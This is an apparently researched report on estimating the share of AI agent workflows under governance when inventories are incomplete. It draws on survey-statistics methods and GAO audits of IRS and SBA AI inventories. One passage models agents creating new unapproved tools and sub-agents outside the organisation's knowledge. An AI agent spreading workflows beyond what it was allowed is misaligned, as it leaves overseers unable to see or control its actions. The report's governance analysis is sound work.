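# Estimating and reporting AI oversight coverage when not all agent workflows are known

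## What a coverage figure counts and how an incomplete inventory inflates it

AI oversight coverage is the share of an organisation's AI agent workflows that it has under governance. The figure matters because agents now do work that can go badly wrong. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) noted, when it issued joint guidance on agents with its counterparts in four other countries, that such systems increasingly form part of mission-critical environments. The main difficulty in calculating coverage is the denominator, which should include every workflow, although the organisation can count only those it has listed. Unlisted workflows are the least likely to have an owner, a risk assessment or any monitoring, so a figure based on the list alone tends to be too high. Census statisticians, epidemiologists and ecologists have long had the same problem with populations they could not fully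 list, and many of the methods that suit AI workflows come from their work.

### The terms

An AI agent is, roughly, software in which a language model chooses actions and tools carry them out, but more exact definitions differ. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a definition that can be tested on office laptops. It counts software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools such as a command shell, a file system or a browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, is stricter. It requires an agent to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. A forty-line script that reads invoices and schedules payments meets the first definition but probably not the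 second, since it does only one thing. The first definition is better for oversight because such a script can misdirect money even if it can do nothing else.

Coverage is best measured in agent workflows. An agent workflow is a recurring piece of work in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Matching supplier invoices to orders is one agent workflow, whether one agent does it or six do. A count of agents would change every time an engineer split one agent into two. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a US federal policy issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), similarly applies its rules to the function that relies on AI, not to the whole information system around it.

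A workflow is consequential if, by the organisation's written criterion, its failure could seriously harm people, money, data or critical systems. The federal counterpart is "high-impact" AI, for which Vought set minimum risk practices. An agency that cannot properly mitigate the risk must stop using the AI.

A governed workflow has a named owner, a completed risk assessment and working monitoring. A workflow can be listed without meeting these requirements. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report separately on testing, impact assessment, independent review and ongoing monitoring for each deployed high-impact use they list, so a use can appear on the federal list with a "no" in all of those fields.

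The inventory is the organisation's official list of its AI workflows. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that agents need such a register, showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The paper adds that the register can double as a dashboard on which executives follow adoption and risk. A dashboard of that kind can divide only by the register's own rows. Hence the need for two ratios whose denominator is larger than the register:

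- coverage = governed consequential workflows ÷ all consequential workflows, listed or not
- completeness = listed consequential workflows ÷ all consequential workflows

### How workflows stay off the list

Shadow AI is AI that people use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. *AI Trust OS* (2026) attributes it to a difference in speed. A developer can connect a new model provider with a single request, but a manual review takes far longer to register the connection, so the inventory is routinely out of date. The paper offers no measurements to support this explanation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports a survey in which 82% of organisations had found at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT staff had not known about, while 68% rated their visibility as high. These results conflict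 less than the Cloud Security Alliance suggests, because a firm that sees 95% of its agents can still find one it missed. They make it likely that most inventories have gaps, but they don't show how large the gaps are.

The clearest example is a script written by staff. As Canale and Soulis point out, a working agent can be a few dozen lines of code with no installer. An inventory of installed products would miss it. Other workflows arrive in software the organisation has already bought, when a supplier adds an agent feature and an administrator switches it on. This involves no new purchase, so there is no purchasing review. Contractors bring their own tools, or run the whole task on their own systems and deliver only the result. OMB tells agencies to list AI embedded in other systems and AI that third parties developed or procured for them, and to include a use when in doubt.

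Agents can also create workflows. According to TechInformed, the five-country guidance covers systems that create sub-agents without continuous human intervention. A temporary sub-agent that helps with one task does not add to a count of workflows, but a scheduled automation that an agent writes and leaves running does. Canale and Soulis model how such tools could accumulate. Each month the organisation retires a share δ of its unapproved tools, a share φ of the tools are themselves agents, and each of those agents produces σ new tools. Employees who use unapproved agents add more. Leaving those additions aside, the number of unapproved tools is multiplied by 1 − δ + σφ each month, so it grows exponentially once σφ exceeds δ. With, say, δ = 0.05, φ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, agents add 6% a month while the organisation retires 5%. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and do not say that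 any organisation has crossed the threshold. Still, the model suggests that an inventory that was complete in January may be a poor guide by December.

### The arithmetic of a missing denominator

A hypothetical firm's inventory lists 240 consequential workflows. Of these, 180 are governed, 30 are not, and the owners of the other 30 did not answer the governance team. The firm's dashboard leaves out the unanswered rows and shows 180/210, or 86%.

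Dropping the 30 workflows whose owners did not answer is a mistake. The US Census Bureau's *Requirements for Calculating and Reporting Response Rates* rule out the equivalent step in business surveys. They define the response rate as R/(E + U), where R is the number of units that responded, E the number eligible, and U the number whose eligibility nobody could establish, so unreturned forms stay in the denominator. By the same logic, the firm should report 180/240, or 75%, as the share of listed workflows that it can show to be governed. Some of these 30 may be governed too, and how much one can infer about them depends on why their owners did not answer.

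Now suppose that the firm really has 400 consequential workflows, a total that it would have to estimate. Completeness is 240/400, or 60%, and coverage is 180/400, or 45%. The two steps fit together in an identity:

coverage = governed share of the listed × completeness

0.45 = 0.75 × 0.60

Writing G for governed workflows, L for listed ones and N for all of them, this is only G/N = (G/L) × (L/N), with L cancelling. It holds on one condition: every governed workflow must appear in the inventory. That is usually a fair approximation, because an owner who completes a risk assessment will normally have registered the workflow first, but a subsidiary with its own risk office could break it. The general form is a weighted average:

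coverage = (governed share of the listed × completeness) + (governed share of the unlisted × (1 − completeness))

If 20 of the firm's 160 unlisted workflows were governed, their governed share would be 12.5%, and coverage would be 0.45 + 0.125 × 0.40 = 0.50.

The dashboard shows 86% whether the firm has 240 consequential workflows or 600, although coverage is 75% in the first case and 30% in the second. If staff find and list 60 of the ungoverned workflows, the dashboard figure drops from 86% to 180/270, or 67%, even though coverage has not changed and completeness has risen from 60% to 75%. This gives a manager whose bonus depends on the dashboard a reason not to look for unlisted workflows.

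Incomplete inventories can also inflate published figures. *AI Identity* (2026) cites a survey by the company Gravitee in which organisations actively monitored or secured an average of 47.1% of their deployed agents. Respondents could answer only for agents they knew about, so the share of all deployed agents is probably lower. The paper contrasts the 47.1% with the 82% confidence that organisations expressed in their ability to govern agents and calls the difference a near-twofold gap. But the ratio means little because the first number is a share of agents and the second measures an attitude.

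### The errors that move the figure

Survey statisticians classified the ways a list can be wrong decades ago. *Survey Coverage* (US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, 1990) starts from Leslie Kish's standard for a perfect list, in which "every element appears on the list separately, once, only once", and nothing else appears. An AI inventory can depart from that standard in each of the same ways.

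Undercoverage, the absence of workflows from the list, does the most damage because checking the listed rows cannot reveal it. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology also warns against assuming that missing units resemble listed ones. Units often go missing because they are new or because nobody reported them to an administrative system, and either reason would make an AI workflow less likely to be governed. The committee also classes non-response as coverage error, but it is a different problem because a workflow whose owner doesn't reply still has a row in the inventory, and somebody can ask again.

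Duplicates arise when two departments register the same workflow, and they can be common. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidate reports of agent failures from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 distinct records, so an uncorrected count would have been 24% too high. They add that merging duplicates does not make a catalogue complete, since it cannot reveal how many events never reached any source.

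Retired entries are rows for workflows that no longer run. Some remain by design, because OMB has agencies keep a discontinued use on the list, with the status "retired", for one more annual inventory. Retired entries can raise or lower the coverage figure. Those with complete paperwork inflate it, while those whose owners didn't answer because the workflow ended long ago can lower it. A row of the second kind should be left out of the denominator once someone has confirmed that the workflow ended.

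One inventory entry can stand for several workflows. OMB allows this for twenty common uses, such as drafting documents and generating code, which an agency may report once no matter how many offices have them. This saves a lot of clerical work, but it can inflate a coverage figure, because one office's risk assessment may be counted for nine others that run the same tool on different data with different permissions.

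A workflow wrongly classified as minor stays in the inventory but drops out of the coverage count. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology describes the same problem in the federal business register, where records without an industry code drop out of every survey that selects businesses by industry. For AI, calling a workflow minor also spares its owner the risk assessment, while improving the reported coverage. FedScoop reports that federal agencies vary substantially in how many uses they disclose as high-impact. Some of that variation surely reflects different missions, but the counts alone are not enough to tell how much comes from agencies interpreting the criterion differently.

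The table applies some invented faults, one at a time, to the firm's 75%.

| Fault in the inventory | Corrected governed share of the listed |
|---|---|
| 20 governed workflows appear twice | 160/220 = 73% |
| 30 governed workflows no longer run | 150/210 = 71% |
| 20 of the 30 unanswered workflows no longer run | 180/220 = 82% |
| One governed row covers ten workflows, only one of them governed | 180/249 = 72% |
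| 40 rows marked minor are consequential, and 4 of them are governed | 184/280 = 66% |

None of these changes the figure nearly as much as undercoverage, which lowers it from 75% to 45%. The corrections also change completeness, so the firm cannot multiply each new percentage by 0.60. For example, if the list has 20 duplicates, it holds 220 distinct workflows. If the true total is still 400, completeness is 55% and coverage is 160/400, or 40%.

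### Workflows, traffic and consequence

Even a perfect inventory leaves open what to count. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) groups different releases and configurations of a product under one entry. That suits a product catalogue, but it would not show which of a firm's twelve installations have a monitor. Totals are also hard to compare over time when the counting rules change. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the previous year's federal count at about 2,133 and attributes the rise to both fuller reporting and wider use. In the same year, OMB introduced its separate category for common commercial tools. An inventory may therefore grow because more AI is in use, because reporting is more complete, or because the reporting form has changed.

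An organisation can also weight its workflows, by how many actions each carries out or by how much harm each could do. Suppose that one department of the example firm has five consequential workflows, all of them listed:

| Workflow | Actions per month | Worst plausible loss | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers and issuing refunds | 95,000 | $1m | yes |
| Matching supplier invoices | 4,000 | $2m | yes |
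| Changing suppliers' bank details | 600 | $10m | no |
| Granting staff access to systems | 300 | $8m | no |
| Deleting expired customer records | 100 | $4m | no |

The department's coverage is 99% by traffic, since 99,000 of its 100,000 monthly actions come from governed workflows. It is 40% by workflow count, since two of the five workflows are governed, and 12% by possible loss, since those two account for $3m of the $25m total. All three figures are correct. The traffic share is the chance that a randomly picked action came from a governed workflow, which is useful for planning how many alerts to expect. The workflow share measures how far the governance process has reached. The loss-weighted share is the most relevant to a board worried about a serious loss.

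Business statisticians face the same skew, because a few large companies account for most of an industry's sales. Thompson and Oliver, in *Response Rates in Business Surveys*, explain that the Census Bureau therefore computes two response rates, one that counts every business equally and one that weights each by a key quantity such as sales. A firm could also calculate both unweighted and weighted coverage of its agents, but weighting by loss or traffic requires more information. Loss estimates are judgements, so whoever makes them can influence the result. Traffic shares usually come from logs, and an agent on a contractor's laptop may never use the systems that keep them. The firm has neither figure for an unlisted workflow, though it may be able to estimate how many such workflows there are.

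## What can be inferred about workflows with missing records

The example firm lacks information about two groups of workflows. The first is the 30 listed workflows whose owners did not answer. The firm still knows a good deal about these, including how many there are, which department runs each one and what tool it uses, so they can change the governed share of the list only within fixed limits. The second group is the workflows that appear in no record. The firm does not know their departments, their tools or even their number, so they can lower coverage almost to zero.

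### Why a record is missing

How far the firm can trust the answers it has depends on why the others are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians now classify these processes as missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Rubin's paper never mentions MCAR and defines MAR only for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors mean every pattern that could have occurred. The plain definitions in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* are precise enough for an inventory.

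Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same probability of being missing. Suppose a mail fault deletes 30 of the firm's 240 questionnaires at random. The remaining 210 are then a random sample of the list, and any error in the dashboard's 86% is due only to chance.

Data are missing at random if that probability is the same within groups that the analyst can observe. The sales department might be closing its quarter when the form arrives, and so answer less often than engineering. Within each department, though, the owner of an ungoverned workflow is as likely to answer as the owner of a governed one:

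P(answer | department, governed) = P(answer | department, not governed)

Data are missing not at random if the probability that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all recorded data. For example, a workflow owner who never did the risk assessment may ignore a form that asks when it was done.

The firm can check whether sales answered less often than engineering, but not whether ungoverned workflows within sales got fewer answers than governed ones, because it does not know which of the workflows with no answer are governed. Treating the answers as missing at random is therefore an assumption, and the economist Charles Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that it is rarely credible for data from passive observation, which would include a governance questionnaire.

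### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting gives each group its proper share of the total, to make up for groups that answered less often. Suppose that the firm's 240 listed workflows divide like this:

| Department | Listed | Answered | Governed, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 150 | 150 | 144 (96%) |
| Sales | 90 | 60 | 36 (60%) |

All 30 silent workflows are in sales, which has the lower governed rate, so the dashboard gives sales too little weight. Reweighting by department gives (150 × 0.96 + 90 × 0.60)/240 = 198/240, or 82.5%, instead of 86%. This estimate is right if the records are missing at random, because then about 60% of the silent sales workflows, or 18 of the 30, are governed, as in the rest of sales. The firm could reweight by tool in the same way.

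If owners in sales didn't respond because they had no risk assessment, perhaps only 10 of the 30 are governed. The true share is then 190/240, or 79%, and the reweighted figure is still more than three points too high. Reweighting can also increase the error. Suppose 28 of the 30 are governed, and their owners ignored the form because they had already sent in the same paperwork. The true share is then 208/240, or 87%, so the dashboard was off by one point and the reweighted figure is off by four. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) describes the same risk in a US government staff survey, where reweighting by group can fail or add bias if satisfaction itself determines who responds.

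*Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives an example from the 2006 Dutch election. Three pollsters used web panels and reweighted the answers, and their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 seats per party. A study that interviewed a random sample face to face was off by an average of 0.4. One election can't separate the effect of self-selection from that of the interview method, but reweighting did not make the web panels as accurate as the random sample.

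Unlisted workflows are usually missing not at random, because registration normally comes with a risk assessment, and a developer who wants to avoid the assessment has a reason not to register. There are exceptions, such as a database migration that drops rows by accident. Reweighting for unlisted workflows also requires each department's true total, which the firm lacks. Even if the firm learned that engineering and sales had 200 workflows each, reweighting would give (200 × 0.96 + 200 × 0.60)/400, or 78%, but actual coverage would be 45% if the 180 known governed workflows were the only governed ones.

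### Learning about the silent owners

The timing of answers can give some idea of what the silent owners would have said. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* proposes modelling when responses arrive as a way to detect bias that reweighting misses. In a review of non-response methods, *The Hidden 25 Percent* (Smith, 1981) describes a simpler version that extrapolates from how hard each answer was to get. Suppose that 120 of the 130 workflows whose owners answered the first message were governed (92%), as were 45 of the 55 whose owners needed one reminder (82%) and 15 of the 25 whose owners needed two (60%). If the decline continues, the rate among the 30 workflows whose owners never answered is below 60%, and 10 governed workflows would be a reasonable guess.

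The weakness of this method is that people who never answer may differ from those who answer late. Smith reports good results in mail surveys where researchers could check the extrapolation against known facts about everyone on the list, but also reports that two statisticians warned against using it except in exceptional circumstances. With 30 workflows there is little reason to extrapolate, because someone can telephone each owner and look at the monitoring. Neither approach helps with unlisted workflows, whose owners never received a form.

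### How large the bias can be

Undercoverage makes the governed share of the list differ from coverage by a simple amount. Write m for the unlisted share of all consequential workflows, and g₁ and g₀ for the governed rates of listed and unlisted ones. Coverage is (1 − m)g₁ + m·g₀, and subtracting this from g₁ leaves

undercoverage bias = m × (g₁ − g₀)

With 160 of 400 workflows unlisted and none of those governed, the bias is 0.40 × (0.75 − 0), or 30 points, which is the gap between 75% and 45%. Bethlehem derives this formula for web surveys that miss people without internet access, and warns that the bias may persist as access spreads, because the people still without it may differ more and more from everyone else. The same could happen with an inventory. Suppose that 20 of the 160 unlisted workflows are governed, and the firm lists the easiest 80, including all 20 of those. The unlisted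 share falls from 40% to 20%, but the gap between the two governed rates stays at 62.5 points (75% against 12.5% before, 62.5% against zero after). The bias falls from 25 points to 12.5 only because the unlisted share halved.

The formula for non-response has the same shape. If 10 of the silent 30 are governed, the dashboard's bias as a measure of the listed workflows is

(30/240) × (180/210 − 10/30) = 0.125 × 0.524 = 6.5 points

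which is the difference between 180/210 and 190/240. With a true total of 400, the 190 governed workflows would make coverage 47.5%. The dashboard's 86% would then be 38 points too high, with 6.5 points of that due to silent owners and the other 32 to unlisted workflows.

Bethlehem also gives a more general form, for cases where the chance of an answer varies from one unit to the next. Let ρ be the probability that a workflow's owner answers, and let Y be 1 if the workflow is governed and 0 if not. Then

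bias ≈ covariance of ρ and Y ÷ average of ρ

Suppose that owners of governed workflows respond with probability 180/190 and owners of ungoverned ones with probability 30/50. The average response probability ρ is 0.875 and its covariance with governed status is 0.057, which again gives 6.5 points. The same formula covers unlisted workflows, which have ρ = 0. If the 240 listed workflows have ρ = 1 and 180 of the 400 workflows are governed, the covariance is 0.18 and the average is 0.60, which gives the 30 points of undercoverage bias.

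Missing answers don't bias the estimate if governance is unrelated to an owner's chance of answering, however many owners stay silent. If the two are related, the bias grows as the average chance of answering (ρ) falls, and a large number of answers doesn't prevent it. Bethlehem compares Statistics Netherlands' ordinary surveys, which had response rates of about 70%, with an open web survey that 170,000 people filled in. Those volunteers were only 1.3% of Dutch adults, so the largest possible bias was about 13 times greater than in the ordinary surveys.

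### Worst-case bounds

Both formulas require the governed rate of workflows that nobody has observed. Manski's approach is to leave that rate unknown and work out every value of the total that it allows. For the listed workflows, the law of total probability gives

governed share = P(governed | answered) × P(answered) + P(governed | silent) × P(silent)

The firm knows every term except P(governed | silent). If that probability is x, the governed share of the list is 0.857 × 0.875 + x × 0.125, or 0.75 + 0.125x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the share is between 75% and 87.5%. The width of this range, 12.5 points, equals the share of listed workflows whose owners did not answer.

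Very little can be inferred when the response rate is much lower. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the method to a 2024 US presidential poll that reached 1,532 voters after calls to more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. The usual calculation gives Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without assumptions about the non-respondents, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. A larger sample would not help, because it would add non-respondents as well as answers. Reweighting by age or education would not help either, unless the pollster knew something about the non-respondents in each group.

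Dominitz and Manski's point estimate is the middle of the range, which minimizes the largest possible error. For the firm's listed workflows, that would be 81%, at most 6.25 points from the true figure. The dashboard's 86% could be off by as much as 10.7 points.

Knowing why owners did not respond can narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection and others because people had moved away. The paper treats both reasons as unrelated to HIV status, which tightens the bounds without any assumption about people whose results were missing for other reasons. Similarly, if the firm's own mail system lost 12 of the 30 missing questionnaires, the firm could treat those workflows as a random subset and set them aside. The range for the other 228 would then be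 180/228 to 198/228, or 79% to 87%. The firm should be strict about which reasons it accepts. It should not set aside a workflow because its owner has left the company, since a workflow without an owner is more likely to be ungoverned.

Unlisted workflows add a difficulty that the poll did not have. Dominitz and Manski knew what share of voters had not responded, whereas the firm does not know what share of its workflows is unlisted. It can only calculate a range for each possible total:

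| True total | Coverage if no unlisted workflow is governed | Coverage if any number of them may be |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 75–87.5% | 75–87.5% |
| 300 | 60–70% | 60–90% |
| 400 | 45–52.5% | 45–92.5% |
| 600 | 30–35% | 30–95% |

The lower bound is 180 divided by the total number of workflows, so it falls towards zero as the total grows. At 1,800 workflows it would be 10%. Without some limit on the total, the firm can say only that coverage is above zero and, if no unlisted workflow is governed, no higher than 87.5%.

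### Is an unlisted workflow always ungoverned?

The two columns differ greatly, so it matters a lot whether unlisted workflows can be governed. A subsidiary with its own risk office may well have unlisted workflows that are governed.

Company-wide technical controls are a harder case. Suppose the firm sends all requests to language models through one gateway, which logs them and blocks any that break a rule. Requests from an unregistered script would still pass through the gateway, which might prevent harm. But the script would not count as governed, because it would have no named owner or risk assessment. If the gateway's monitoring works for the 180 governed workflows and 100 of the 160 unlisted ones, at least 280 of the 400 workflows (70%) have working monitoring, while coverage is 45%. The firm should report the two figures separately, because if it counted those 100 unlisted workflows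 as governed, coverage would measure only monitoring.

The firm can also make an assumption between "none" and "any number" of the unlisted workflows being governed. Dominitz and Manski show that a modest assumption, that between 30% and 70% of the people who did not respond to the poll preferred Trump, reduces the margin of error from 49.3 points to 19.7. After asking its subsidiaries, the firm might similarly assume that at most a quarter of unlisted workflows are governed. With a total of 400 workflows, coverage would then be between 180/400 and (210 + 40)/400, or 45% to 62.5%. This range is wider than the 45–52.5% that results from assuming none are governed, but it is easier to defend.

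### How many unlisted workflows would break a target

A firm that cannot estimate how many unlisted workflows it has can instead calculate how many it would take to change its conclusion about oversight coverage. Medical statisticians routinely use this approach for patients who drop out of trials. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes a tipping-point analysis of two trials, evoke and evoke+, in which analysts assumed steadily worse results for missing patients to find the point at which the trial's conclusion would change. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) recommends the method for researchers who cannot name a likely value for an unknown quantity but can recognise an implausible one. Managers are often in that position, since many who could not say how many unlisted workflows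 their firm has would still doubt that it has fewer than twenty.

Suppose that the firm's board wants coverage of at least 70%. Let s be the number of silent workflows that are governed, u the number of unlisted workflows and r the governed share of those. The firm meets the target if

180 + s + r·u ≥ 0.70 × (240 + u)

which, for r below 0.70, rearranges to u ≤ (12 + s)/(0.70 − r). The table gives the largest number of unlisted workflows that the target can survive.

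| Governed among the silent 30 | r = 0 | r = 25% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 26 | 60 |
| 10 | 31 | 48 | 110 |
| All 30 | 60 | 93 | 210 |

If none of the silent or unlisted workflows is governed, the firm meets the 70% target with at most 17 unlisted workflows, which put coverage at 180/257, just over 70%. If all the silent workflows are governed but none of the unlisted ones are, the limit is 60, which puts coverage at 210/300, exactly 70%. If half of the unlisted workflows are also governed, the limit rises to 210.

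### Are such wide ranges any use?

Manski bases his argument for bounds on what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. People who disagree about stronger assumptions can still accept a range based on almost none. The firm's head of governance may think that the silent owners are merely busy, while an auditor suspects that they are hiding something, but both must agree that between 75% and 87.5% of the listed workflows are governed. If the head of governance then reports 86%, the auditor can see how much of that figure depends on assuming that the silent owners are merely busy.

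Critics usually object that the ranges are too wide to act on. Smith calculated that if 25% of people don't respond to a survey and half the respondents are women, women could make up anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5% of the population, a range he called "too wide for most useful purposes". He added that the largest possible bias is a poor guide to the probable bias. Manski himself recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case analysis of non-response in 1954, later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful.

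Smith is right about his example, since anyone could guess the share of women more closely than that. But whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. If there are 400 workflows in total and none of the unlisted ones are governed, coverage is 45–52.5%. That is clearly below a 70% target, so the board does not need a more exact figure. With a range of 60–90%, the board could not tell whether coverage met the target, and narrowing the range with a doubtful assumption would only hide the need for more evidence.

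The evidence required also depends on whether the firm wants to show that it misses the target or meets it. A minimum for the number of unlisted workflows is enough to show that it misses. For example, an auditor could show this by finding 61 unlisted workflows that were ungoverned, provided that any still unlisted were ungoverned too. Showing that the firm meets the target requires a maximum. A search that finds only five unlisted workflows does not provide one, because it may have missed many more. Comparing overlapping lists or searching a random sample of teams can help to set a maximum.

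## What outside reviews found missing from inventories and monitoring

An outside reviewer can look for unlisted workflows without relying on the people who keep the inventory. Each one found raises the minimum number that the inventory missed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, this way.

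### The audit of the US tax agency

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) examines the IRS's internal inventory as of June 2025, when it had 126 active entries, up from ten in August 2022. Each entry is a "use case", an application of AI to a particular business need. Some are chatbots and others are models that pick tax returns for audit, so the count includes much that is not an agent workflow. "Active" covers everything from initial approval to operation, and 77 of the 126 were still in development.

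Coverage calculated from the published inventory would miss many uses that the IRS had on record. In December 2024, the published inventory had 49 IRS entries and the internal one had 107, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. The IRS could have published 61 of its June 2025 entries, but only 25 of those appeared individually in the list that its parent department, the Treasury, released in January 2026.

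GAO's auditors checked the inventory entries for empty fields, duplicates and inconsistent dates. To find AI uses missing from the inventory, they read IRS documents, including some from GAO's other reviews, and interviewed officials in the units where something seemed to be missing. They also asked procurement officials how they identified AI in contracts. The auditors followed leads rather than searching at random, and one lead came from a separate GAO review of how the IRS verifies taxpayers' identities.

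GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of use cases had no statement of expected benefits, nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage of development, and at least 10% left out a business unit that was involved. The 62 should not be reported as a share of the 126, because GAO included inactive entries in at least one of these checks. A missing status is the most serious of these problems for a coverage figure, because nobody can tell whether the entry belongs in the denominator.

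The IRS had chosen to accept some of these gaps. Its AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff in early 2025 and suspended its quality reviews. Officials said they would rather have an entry with only a name, a contact and a business unit than no entry. For measuring coverage, they were right, because an incomplete entry still counts in the denominator and someone can call the contact.

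GAO and the IRS disagreed about how to count entries in the inventory. One tool was first used to select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units now used it to select returns for enforcement, but the inventory listed all three uses in one row. Another row covered both a code translator and a chatbot that answers questions about code. GAO wanted to split both rows, which would add three entries. The IRS replied that the audit uses had similar goals and that the two coding tools served one scenario. GAO has the better argument about the audit tool, since each unit applies it to different taxpayers and may create different risks.

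### Which uses were missing

The IRS had not inventoried the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometric identification, and IRS officials told GAO they had not known ID.me was using AI. The agency's Criminal Investigation unit had not listed several contractor-provided AI tools that gather online information for criminal cases. Officials responsible for the missing entries knew that the IRS had an AI governance process, but not that it applied to contracted AI. Criminal Investigation officials also found the 2024 federal rules unclear about commercial tools and worried that an entry might reveal sensitive information outside law enforcement. They planned to submit seven more use cases.

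If all seven were active in June 2025, the inventory was at most 95% complete (126 of 133 use cases). It may have been much less complete, because about 80% of the listed use cases involved a contractor in some way, and as of May 2025 procurement officials had made no effort to review all existing contracts for AI. One official said that thousands of documents remained unexamined.

Procurement officials doubted that a keyword search would find every AI contract, because contracts usually describe the result the agency wants and not the technology. The ID.me case gives this objection some support, since a contract may not mention AI if the officials responsible for the service do not know that it uses AI. But an official who had tested keyword searches thought they were feasible, and the IRS already owned contract software, listed in the AI inventory, with an AI feature for searching full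 texts. Even a search that missed half of the AI contracts would have given the IRS a better minimum count than it had.

The omitted uses are probably not a random sample of the IRS's AI. OMB presumes several kinds of law enforcement AI to be high-impact. GAO does not say whether the Criminal Investigation tools are among them, but a tool that helps build criminal cases is more likely to qualify than one that summarises meetings. The inventory's coverage of consequential uses could therefore be much lower than the 95% ceiling for all uses. For example, if 13 of the 126 listed uses and all seven missing ones were consequential, the inventory would include 95% of all uses but only 65% (13 of 20) of the consequential ones.

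### Late registration as evidence

Registration dates can help estimate how many workflows are still unlisted. GAO found that the IRS had begun 43 use cases before August 2022, when it first published an inventory, but did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. Another 27 appeared several months after they began, and 11 took one to two years or longer. GAO does not say whether the 11 overlap with the other groups, so the three numbers cannot be added. One system, which looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS computers, began in November 2022 and was added to the inventory 31 months later.

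These dates show how incomplete the first inventory was. It had ten entries, but the 43 use cases that the IRS listed later had already begun, so at least 53 existed and the inventory held at most 19% (10/53) of them. Part of the shortfall was legitimate, because the IRS could keep sensitive uses off a public list and the federal definition of a reportable use later changed. A reader in 2022 could not have worked out from the ten entries how many were missing.

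An organisation can also use past delays to estimate how many recent workflows its current inventory lacks. Epidemiologists correct recent case counts in this way when doctors' reports arrive late. The organisation first takes workflows old enough for even the slow registrations to have arrived, and calculates what share of them were on the list by each age. Call that share F. If the list now holds n workflows of a given age, then

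estimated number begun = n ÷ F

Suppose that the example firm's 240 listed consequential workflows have the following start dates.

| Began | Listed now (n) | Share of older workflows listed by that age (F) | Estimated number begun | Still unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 years ago | 120 | 100% | 120 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 years ago | 72 | 90% | 80 | 8 |
| 6 to 12 months ago | 30 | 75% | 40 | 10 |
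| In the last 6 months | 18 | 30% | 60 | 42 |
| Total | 240 | | 300 | 60 |

The firm would estimate that it has 300 workflows, 60 of them unlisted. If none of the 60 is governed, coverage is between 60% and 70%, depending on the 30 workflows whose owners did not answer. But if the true total is 400, the method has missed another 100 workflows that nobody would ever have registered. These have no recorded delay, so they cannot affect F. The IRS's criminal-investigation tools might have stayed in that group if OMB had not issued clearer rules, because their owners did not think the earlier rules applied to them.

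The estimate is also sensitive to the share of new workflows assumed to be on the list. If only 20% are normally listed by that age, the 18 newest listed workflows represent 90 workflows, and the estimated total still unlisted rises from 60 to 90. If 40% are normally listed, the 18 represent 45, and the total unlisted falls to 45.

Past delays are a good guide only if people register workflows about as quickly as they used to. Two of the IRS's use cases date from 2008, long before there was an inventory. Their delays can't be used to estimate how fast owners register new uses today, and including them would exaggerate the backlog. Delays from before the staff cuts would probably understate it, because the cuts left fewer people to follow up with owners. Registration also came in waves. The governance team sent requests to the whole agency in October 2024 and August 2025 but none in between,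 so by June 2025 no request had gone out since the start of a use case that began that January. The usual delay would have been a poor guide to whether that use case was registered yet.

If workflow owners register no faster than before, the firm can treat the result as a minimum but should not take it as an estimate of everything unlisted.

### When an organisation discloses nothing

Poor inventories are an old problem in the US government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and the other three reported none. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The auditors compared the inventories with the reporting rules, which is a good way to find empty fields but a weak test of whether an agency that reports no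 AI has none.

The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory while it was adopting AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on small business contracting, found that the agency had a number of AI uses at various stages before 2025. It paused them all in March 2025 to review its policies, and by April 2026 it had exempted only seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. It published its first inventory in March 2026, during the pause, although federal reporting requirements had been in development since 2020. Officials could not determine why there had been no earlier inventories, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation.

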